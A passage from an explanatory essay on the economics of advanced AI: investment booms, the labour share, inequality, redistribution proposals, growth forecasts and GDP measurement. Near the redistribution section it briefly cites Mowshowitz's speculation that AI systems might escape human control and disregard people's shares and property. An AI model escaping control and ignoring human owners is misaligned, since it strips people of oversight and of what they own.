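| 5 | 150 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The learning speed is 0.25 for the slow learners and 1 for the fast ones. The slow learners stay optimistic until capital reaches the threshold of 200. Prices still fall as they learn the truth, but capital keeps growing. The fast learners become too pessimistic during the second year. Prices crash, investment drops, and capital shrinks back towards its old level.

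After a successful boom, workers earn higher wages, although their share of income is smaller. Interest rates rise during the boom but end lower than they began. The owners of capital bear most of the cost, because they cut their consumption to fund the investment and then lose money when prices fall. Even if the boom fails, wages don't drop below where they started.

The January version of the paper explained the crash differently. Caballero argued that high prices could be justified as long as investors stayed confident, because the resulting investment would make the economy rich enough to support those prices. But a loss of confidence could bring prices down even if nothing else had changed. Investment would then collapse, and the weaker economy would prove the pessimists right. In the July revision, investors are mistaken until disappointing evidence corrects them, and a crash that comes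 late enough no longer stops the economy from reaching the high level of capital.

Caballero uses the model to show what is possible and doesn't estimate how close the United States is to any threshold. Real investors do seem to expect fast growth. Wachter and Wachter infer from investment data that investors' average expectation is long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a large risk of a worse outcome.

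The model also leaves out the main ways a crash hurts people who don't own shares. In the model, everyone has a job and no bank or fund can fail. A real crash could put people out of work for years even if the data centres eventually proved useful.

The AI boom may also leave less behind than earlier booms did. Telecom companies that went bankrupt in 2002 left cables that people used for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. The buildings and power lines would last longer, but if investment stopped for five years, much of the computing power would need replacing before the boom could restart.

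## If output soars, could almost all of it go to the owners of capital?

Most people could lose out from AI without any slump or crash. If machines could do every job, output might grow enormously while wages shrank to a tiny share of it, and the owners of the machines could spend or invest the rest. Whether this would happen depends on how easily machines can replace workers, who owns the machines, and what governments do.

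### How the labour share depends on substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines. If firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

As machines become more plentiful, each one earns less. With an elasticity below one, earnings per machine fall faster than the number of machines grows, so the owners' share of income shrinks. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare this to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. They keep digging new ones to earn more, until the desert is a swamp and hardly anyone will pay for water. With an elasticity above one, machines keep more of their value and the owners' share grows:

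capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity. Take an economy in which workers receive 60% of income, and suppose capital per worker grows a hundredfold while nothing else changes:

| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 60% |
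| 2 | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | unchanged | 1.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, workers' share falls from 60% to 13%, but their wages more than quadruple. Wages stagnate only in the last row, where adding machines doesn't make workers more productive.

The elasticity today is probably below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. In a 2013 book, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, as long as machines need workers, the savings of the rich push up wages and push down returns. They expect advanced AI to end this correction.

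### When wages rise and when they fall

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots can make everything people buy for less than human labour costs now. Trammell points out that electricity would then no longer be cheap relative to what it could produce, because each kilowatt-hour could do so much valuable work. This challenges the common assumption that wages would drop to the price of the electricity that runs a robot.

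Robots that do exactly what people do are, economically, like extra people. If the number of workers, human and robot, doubles and so does everything they work with, each worker produces as much as before. Wages then stay where they were, while the owners of the robots receive the income from the robots' work.

Wages fall if something important, such as land, can't grow along with the number of robots, because every worker and robot then has less of it. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of income today, so Trammell considers this effect weak for now. It could become strong if robots outnumbered people many times over.

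Wages can also fall because investors move capital away from workers' tools. Suppose investors can pay for tools that workers use or for factories that need no workers. If the factories become more profitable, investors stop replacing workers' tools until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn the same return. In an economy where tools earn 40% of the income they help to produce, doubling the return on workerless factories would cut tools per worker by 69% and wages by 37%. Raising the return tenfold would cut wages by 78%. Wages would not fall in this way if workers' tools improved as quickly as the factories.

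Trammell takes no position on whether average wages would rise or fall, though he sees this movement of capital as a reason for pessimism. Whatever happens to the average, if AI could copy all but a few skills, wages might soar for people with those skills and fall for nearly everyone else.

### Wages set by the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches firmer conclusions by assuming that AI can do any work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He distinguishes work that the economy can't grow without, such as producing energy, from work that people value but growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or the arts. In his model, AI eventually does all the essential work, sometimes alongside people. People keep some of the other work because automating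 it isn't worth the computing.

Computing costs then set a ceiling on wages. Suppose replacing a nurse takes computing that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods a year. No employer would pay the nurse more than $60,000. But a nurse who does the job frees that computing for other uses, so the wage doesn't fall to zero either.

If AI can do everything, output is proportional to the economy's computing plus the computing it would take to replace all its workers. Suppose replacing them would take 100 units. Labour's share of output is then 10% when the economy has 900 units of computing and 1% when it has 9,900. Workers' total pay is the same in both cases.

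By Restrepo's figures, the fall in labour's share of output could take decades. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so existing computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, capacity would have to grow at least 8-million-fold before the labour of eight billion people fell to 1% of output. That would take 23–30 years if capacity doubled every year. Better software could shorten this considerably by letting AI do the same work with less computing.

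Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. The argument works in his model because people in it need only their own labour to produce things. Real workers also need land and tools, whose owners might earn more by letting robots use them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem for scarce resources like land, and it seems to apply to tools as well, given Trammell's point about capital.

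Even if total pay rises, the transition could be hard on individual workers. Firms automate gradually and total wages keep growing when computing is scarce. But if computing is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can end a kind of work almost at once. People with the last skill AI lacks could earn a large premium and then suddenly lose it.

### Who owns capital now

Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. Trammell and Patel cite a recent figure of 44% for American businesses outside farming, leaving 56% for labour. Economists disagree about how much of the apparent fall in labour's share is real. Imas told Patel, a podcast host, that by one estimate it hasn't fallen if the accounting rules are held constant.

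Ownership of capital is far more unequal than pay. Trammell and Patel give these figures for publicly traded shares held by American households in 2023:

| Households by wealth | Share of all stock held |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually a home. Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation, because houses play no part in making robots or computers.

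If all income went to shareholders in these proportions, people in the poorest half would receive on average 2% of the mean income. Output per person would have to grow fiftyfold before their dividends matched today's average income. That would take 15 years at 30% annual growth, and people without shares would still get nothing.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure they found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

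### How fortunes could pull apart

Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep growing beyond that point. Their argument needs all of these premises:

- Machines can replace labour. Some people may still pay to watch human athletes, but machine-made alternatives are good enough that spending doesn't shift heavily towards human work.
- Returns stay high. Because robots no longer need workers, they remain useful as they multiply.
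- The rich save more of their income, as they have in the past.
- The rich also earn higher returns. Large American university endowments did better than small ones from 1980 to 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. Private companies, which most people can't easily invest in, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.
- Nothing breaks up the fortunes. Wars, careless heirs and new entrepreneurs used to do this. But heirs may be unable to spend money that is locked in a trust, and AI entrepreneurs would belong to people who were already rich.

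Small differences in saving and returns add up quickly. Take two people who live entirely on their investments for 30 years:

| | Smaller fortune | Larger fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | 10% | 12% |
| Part of the return reinvested | 50% | 90% |
| Yearly growth | 5% | 10.8% |
| Wealth at the start | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Wealth after 30 years | $432,000 | $217 million |
| Yearly spending at the start | $5,000 | $120,000 |
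| Yearly spending after 30 years | $21,600 | $2.6 million |

The larger fortune starts out 100 times as big as the smaller one and ends up 500 times as big. Most of the widening comes from the difference in saving, since the ratio would still reach about 300 if both earned 10%. If two groups like these each began with half of all wealth, the group that saved more would own 83% after 30 years and 96% after 60.

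The owner of the smaller fortune is still more than four times as rich as before. Living standards can therefore rise for anyone who starts with some capital, even as the gap grows, but a person who starts with none and can't earn a wage has nothing to reinvest.

The same could happen between countries. Poor countries have often grown quickly by importing machines that make their workers more productive. If machines could run without workers, cheap labour would stop attracting investment, and countries that started with little capital would stay relatively poor.

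### Falling returns, competition and land

Albrecht questions the premise that returns on capital stay high. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), he argues that people stop accumulating machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus the 3–5% a year that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they lose value faster. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, it has to keep earning at least 33% a year as more of it is built. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with 20–30% of income still going to workers.

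That would still be at most about half of labour's current share, so Albrecht's argument is stronger against a labour share of zero than against extreme concentration. Obsolescence also has an upside for investors. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, so total useful computing can keep growing even as old chips become worthless.

Lower returns would slow the compounding, though. If both fortunes in the table earned 4%, the larger would be about 160 times the size of the smaller after 30 years, instead of 500 times.

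Competition could stop AI companies from keeping most of the gains. In the interview, Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went largely to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. If openly available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI may turn out more like electricity. Customers would benefit from low prices, and shareholders in ordinary companies would do well too. People with neither wages nor shares would gain much less, because they would still need money to buy even cheap goods.

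Scarce land could limit how much robots earn, but the money would then go to landowners, and most homeowners own very little land. Trammell and Patel point out that the $411,000 price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homebuyers pay mainly for the building and for living near other people. In a world full of robots and solar panels, most income may eventually go to the owners of land and other natural resources, but their share would have to rise a long way from its current 5%.

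### Would people still pay for human work?

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas expects people to keep earning wages in what he calls the relational sector. It consists of goods and services that customers value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. These fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and richer households spend disproportionately on many of them. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

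Imas and a co-author also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They varied whether a human or an AI had made each print and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. People seem to assume that anyone could make more of whatever an AI has made. The experiment supports the idea that human involvement has a value of its own, but extending that result from art prints to half the economy is a large extrapolation.

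Trammell agrees that some goods are "human-intrinsic", as he calls them in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* Hiring musicians, for example, is part of putting on a concert. But he doubts such goods would sustain the labour share. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent more on human performers than the poor have. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then and still spend almost nothing on performers, because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI would probably speed up such inventions.

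This is a strong objection to using today's billionaires to predict what everyone will buy once they are rich. It is weaker against Imas's broader examples, because care and education have remained large parts of rich economies. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and claims only that it won't approach zero.

Workers' share of income could depend more on how much the rich reinvest than on what they like to buy. Suppose half of all consumer spending goes to human services, and machines produce everything else, including new machines. If consumption is 40% of output, workers receive 20% of income, but if the rich reinvest so much that consumption drops to 10% of output, workers receive only 5%.

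Imas thinks the rich would consume more once extra machines earned them less, and points out that past tycoons eventually gave money away or spent it on things like libraries. Patel replies that the tycoons did so partly because they were going to die. If even a few owners kept reinvesting almost everything, they would come to own most of the capital, and their preferences would largely determine what the economy produced.

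### Taxes, shares and cash payments

Redistribution could become easier in one respect. Governments now let people keep high incomes partly to encourage them to work, a reason that doesn't apply to work done by robots. Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. In the 30-year example, a yearly tax of about 5.2% on the larger fortune would keep it at 100 times the smaller one, if its owner didn't change how much he saved.

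Albrecht warns that workers could end up paying for such a tax. If the tax makes investors save less, firms have fewer machines per worker and wages fall. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It matters less once labour's share of income is tiny, because the tax revenue could then be worth far more to workers than the wages they lose, though slower growth would still be a drawback.

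Capital can also move to avoid a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. If one raises its tax and she puts all her new investment in the other, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could go almost anywhere because they wouldn't need local workers. A country that refused to join a global tax might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others, which would make it very hard to punish.

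Some economists would rather tax consumption, because that doesn't discourage investment. But a billionaire who reinvested nearly everything would pay little and keep control of the companies, so the better tax depends on whether the aim is to make everyone comfortable or to limit the power of the rich. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he and his family were safe and very well off. Comfort would be fairly cheap to provide, since if output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone today's average income.

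Governments could also give people shares, an idea known as universal basic capital. Imas likes that this gives people property, whereas a universal basic income leaves them dependent on whoever is in office. But shares take years to pay off, and nobody knows which companies will succeed. He therefore expects a mixture of policies, perhaps including a negative income tax, which guarantees everyone a minimum income and taxes people more as they earn more. Trammell isn't very worried about choosing shares because, leaving aside the smallest American firms, private companies make up well under 20% of the total value of firms. Restrepo suggests treating computing itself as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

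| Remedy | Main economic difficulty | What it assumes about political power |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital | Owners can move capital or save less | Governments can overrule the richest people and cooperate with each other |
| Shares for everyone | Slow to pay off, and some companies will fail | Later governments protect small shareholders' property |
| Cash payments | Need a lasting source of tax revenue | Voters can defend the payments when nobody needs their labour |

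Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after workers lose their economic importance. They suggest that people might keep some influence if the ability to cause destruction remained widespread. This is the least convincing part of their essay. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, argues that human fighters would become as useless as human workers, so threats would give people no leverage. Widespread access to weapons would also be terrible to rely on.

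Mowshowitz doubts that human owners would be secure either. If AI systems could hold property, they would probably invest better than people and end up owning most of it. If they escaped human control, they might have no reason to respect anyone's shares, leaving the richest investors as badly placed as everyone else.

If people do keep control, they would be wise to set up any redistribution early. Workers can strike and governments depend on taxing their wages, which gives ordinary people bargaining power they may not have after full automation. But an early, heavy tax on capital would hurt wages more than a later one, because firms would still need workers. Broad share ownership avoids some of that harm if governments pay for it with a tax on consumption, and it would still be useful if full automation never came.

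## How much could AI raise economic growth?

Some forecasters expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, while others expect the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether and when machines could do every job that production needs.

### Machines that build machines

As long as machines need people to run them, each extra one adds less than the last, and long-run growth depends on better technology. This would change if robots could do every job, including building more robots. Trammell and Korinek start from the extreme case, in which machines replace people perfectly:

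output = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. The number of workers hardly changes while the machines multiply, so output soon becomes roughly A × K. It then grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth rate = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If 5% wear out, growth is:

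| Yearly output per $1 of machines | 20% of output saved | 40% of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $1 | 15% | 35% |
| $2 | 35% | 75% |

The 3% case uses roughly the US figures for saving, depreciation and output per dollar of capital in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Full automation therefore wouldn't guarantee explosive growth. To grow by 30% a year, an economy that saved 20% of its output would need machines that produced $1.75 a year for every dollar they cost.

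Machines could become that productive because companies would have a strong incentive to improve them once a shortage of workers no longer limited their use. Growth would then keep speeding up. If A started at $1 and rose by 10% a year, an economy that saved 20% would grow by 15% in the first year and by 47% ten years later.

Full automation may not need a sudden breakthrough in robotics. Trammell and Korinek point out that if wages keep rising and the cost of a robot that can do any job doesn't, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than a human worker.

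### Could saving or natural resources hold growth back?

Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. People might save less as they got richer, which would slow the building of machines, but higher returns would also make saving more rewarding. Saving could fall fast enough only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they grew rich.

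Natural resources are a more serious limit because robots can't make more land. If land's share of income stays constant, long-run growth follows a simple rule:

growth rate = growth in technology ÷ share of income going to inputs that can't multiply

Workers and land, the inputs that cannot be multiplied today, together receive about two thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year produces economic growth of 1.5% a year. After full automation, only land and other natural resources could not be multiplied. If they received 5% of income, the same 1% improvement would produce growth of 20% a year.

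Resources could eventually become a much tighter limit on growth if nothing could substitute for them. Trammell and Korinek think this is a long way off, partly because sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth and found that many of the objections lacked numbers. For example, critics point out that physical limits must stop growth at some point, but they rarely work out how fast the economy could grow before reaching those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in that figure, because it comes from applying economic models to conditions that nobody has observed.

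### What if AI also did the research?

Ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate implying that research effort has to grow by about 3% for every 1% improvement in technology to keep progress from slowing.

If AI did all the research while people still did the other work, a 1% improvement in technology would make the economy 1% larger, which would pay for 1% more computing for research. The extra research would improve technology by another third of a percent, the next round would add a ninth of a percent, and each later round would add less. Automated research alone would therefore raise long-run growth only a little.

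The result changes if machines also do much of the ordinary work. When machines earn two thirds of all income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 3%, because the economy also builds more machines. Research then grows by 3%, which improves technology by another 1%, so the gains no longer fade. If the machines' share is above two thirds, each round is bigger than the one before and growth explodes.

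Even if the gains eventually faded, growth could be very fast for a while. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That is at least 100 times Restrepo's estimate of how many brains existing computers could match, because the higher figure is based on more chips and less computing per brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers would grow 64-fold in five years.

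Research has also yielded much larger gains in computing than in the economy as a whole. Past progress in chips and AI software suggests that each round of automated research in these fields could lead to a larger one, even without robots.

Several things could prevent this. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a million extra researchers might add little. AI researchers may also need data that only real factories and customers can generate. Companies might invest less in research if they expected a rival to make each invention obsolete within months. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that automating production would raise growth more reliably than automating research. But automated research could also lead sooner to robots that can do everything else.

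### Why a few human tasks can hold back the rest

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, according to the economist Charles Jones (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

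Jones explains this with weak links, or bottlenecks. A product usually needs many different tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for too little of another. Spending on computers fits this explanation. Information technology's share of GDP has stayed at roughly 2–3% since 1985, according to slides from the Hoover Institution (2025), even as computing became cheaper. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

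How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Take an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half. Output is then

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ the amount of each task)

In a simple model with ten equally important tasks, output is 1 divided by the average of 1 ÷ the amount done of each task. At first, people do one unit of every task, so output is 1. If AI makes five of the tasks unlimited, 1 ÷ the amount falls to zero for those five, so the average drops to 0.5 and output only doubles. If AI makes nine tasks unlimited, the average drops to 0.1 and output is ten times its original level.

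These results assume that the displaced workers do nothing useful afterwards. If they can move to the remaining tasks and do them just as well, output rises much more:

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 90% | 10 times as high | 100 times as high |
| 99% | 100 times as high | 10,000 times as high |
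| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Growth can therefore be fast despite bottlenecks. A hundredfold rise in output over 30 years would mean growth of nearly 17% a year. But the gains are much smaller if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by only 2.7 if displaced workers stay idle, and by 27 if they move to the remaining tasks.

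Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to show how constant automation could produce steady growth. With an elasticity of one half and plenty of machines, growth is about twice the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, the economy grows by 2%, much as it has for 150 years. Machines would have to take over about 12% a year to produce 30% growth.

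### What past automation implies about AI

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. They had ChatGPT list about 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. At any given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

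If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less since then, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with an elasticity of 0.3, in a model where automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

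In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out some limit that would matter before then. Slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show a newer figure for this version of 13% growth in 2040.

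The difference between the two versions depends on how much of each gain in output comes back through research:

feedback = (growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ growth in total output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the past rate of 1.7%, the feedback is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or about 1. More exactly, it is 0.95, so a 1% rise in output eventually leads to a further 0.95% rise. Each round is slightly smaller than the last, so growth never becomes infinite, though it slowly climbs towards 19% a year. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, the feedback is about 2 and growth accelerates without limit.

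The long-run predictions are sensitive to the model's assumptions. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of one half and found that growth would eventually explode even if automation continued at its past pace. Two months later, they used the lower elasticity and made other changes, and growth no longer exploded. The predictions for the next few decades changed less, with the gain in 2060 falling from 19% to 13%.

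The historical figures are also fragile because they rely on ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation happened, a step Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement". If automation actually happened half as fast, the advantage of machines shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The slow version also assumes that AI will take over tasks at about the same pace as earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. But the pace of automation matters just as much, and recent evidence suggests that AI is advancing much faster than earlier machines did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly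 and are getting harder to measure*). Most physical work has changed much more slowly, so the past is a better guide there.

### If AI did all the office work

Jones and Tonetti also consider what would happen if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, GDP would rise by only about 19%, because the economy would still need the other two thirds.

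In this calculation, the former office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining would take time, so the actual gain would probably start near 19% and rise. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19% would add nearly two percentage points a year to growth, and 48% would add about four. Either would be a huge boom by American standards, though not explosive growth.

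Unlimited software would matter far less. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so an unlimited supply would raise GDP by about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half. This estimate leaves out anything that unlimited software might help people invent.

### When no human task is left

If even 3% of essential tasks always needed people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. If machines could do every task, output would depend only on the number of machines and how productive they were, as in the AK model, and growth would explode.

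Yet in the slow version, these opposite futures look the same for about 75 years, so growth over the next few decades can't show whether machines will ever do the last few tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks aren't human labour. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy might then limit growth more than a shortage of workers would.

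In Restrepo's model, growth doesn't depend on some jobs that people value, so humans could keep doing them without slowing the economy. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such jobs, because it treats every task as essential.

Growth can also take off before automation is complete. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that if tasks become automatable faster than firms can build machines to do them, people will still do some tasks that machines could do. An extra machine can then replace a worker, so growth depends on how fast the economy builds machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which fast enough automation leads to explosive growth despite bottlenecks.

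The prediction of human-level robots by 2030 is much more speculative than the argument about what they would do to growth. The robots would have to work reliably in kitchens, mines and building sites, and companies would need to build enormous numbers of them. If they arrived in 2040, growth could still be modest that year and become explosive soon afterwards.

### How Acemoglu arrived at less than 1%

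The best-known low estimate dates from 2024, when the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, splits this into four parts:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI could do × share of those where it pays × labour's share of costs × labour saved per task

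Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable in about 23% of those, or just under 5% of all tasks. Labor makes up about 54% of the cost of those tasks, and AI would cut that labor cost by about 27%. Multiplying the four figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. MIT Sloan puts the gain in GDP closer to 1%, since higher productivity also encourages investment.

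The result is very sensitive to these inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these inputs in 2024 and expected AI to raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate of how much work AI would affect is out of date, since Americans already use AI for about 5% of their working hours. It saves them 1.4–2.2% of all working hours, according to Meng and Chen's figures. If people used the saved time as productively as the rest, and labour is still 54% of costs, productivity would already be about 0.8–1.2% higher, which is more than Acemoglu expected after ten years. However, people may overstate how much time AI saves them, or spend some of it on longer breaks.

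The saving per task has hardly changed. At 0.36 hours saved per hour of AI use, a task that used to take 1.36 hours now takes one, a saving of 26%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. But his figure came from experiments in which AI helped people with their work, and AI agents that do a whole task could save much more. If AI were profitable to use in 80% of the tasks it could do and saved 80% of the labour in them, the formula would give a gain of about 7%, ten times the original estimate.

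Even this would leave out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this omission is the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper, and that moderately greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula was reasonable for estimating savings from the chatbots of 2023, but it is a poor way to estimate the effects of AI that invents things.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why research matters so much to growth. The light bulb made people more productive, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The electric dynamo and the microscope raised growth for longer, the dynamo because it led to many other inventions and the microscope because it improved research itself. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists a 2023 forecast that includes both a temporary and a longer-term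 effect on growth. In it, AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and adds a lasting percentage point to annual growth, so output nearly doubles in 20 years.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year, which is half a percentage point above the usual official and private medium-run forecasts.

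The experts predicted growth of about 4% a year by 2050 if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, but Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a figure of 3.5% from the research team.

| Forecast | Predicted growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points extra a year for ten years | AI lowers costs in about 5% of tasks and doesn't speed up research |
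| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | 2.5% a year per person by 2075 | Machines keep improving at their past rate |
| Karger and colleagues, median | 2.5% a year | AI advances a lot by 2030 but changes the economy slowly |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | About 4% a year by 2050 | AI surpasses people at many tasks by 2030 |
| Jones, fast version | 13% a year per person by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
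| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Robots can do general physical work by about 2030 |

These are predictions about how much the economy will produce, and real GDP might not record all of it.

The experts in the survey disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their forecast for rapid progress implies strong bottlenecks. Twenty years of growth at 4%, instead of the 2025 rate of 2.4%, would make the economy about 36% larger. The bottleneck formula gives almost the same gain if machines take over half of all tasks, the elasticity is 0.3 and every displaced worker stays idle. That seems too pessimistic for a world in which AI surpassed people at many physical tasks two decades earlier.

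Economists gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That estimate now looks low for mental work, since METR found that public AI models could already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It looks more reasonable for physical work.

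## Would real GDP record the change if AI transformed production?

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many goods, weighted by current spending on each. A good that becomes almost free gets almost no weight, so AI could make many things far more abundant while measured growth rose only modestly. Real GDP may therefore not show how much an economy can produce, although growth forecasts usually treat it as a measure of that.

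Part of the problem is that statisticians miss some output, such as free services, which better data could fix. But even with perfect data, the average used to calculate real GDP gives strange results when people's tastes change as they get richer.

### How a fast-growing good loses its weight

Under chain-weighting, each good contributes its growth rate times its share of spending to real GDP growth. If a good makes up 5% of spending and its output doubles in a year, it adds 5 percentage points to growth. Once its share has shrunk to 0.5%, another doubling adds only half a point.

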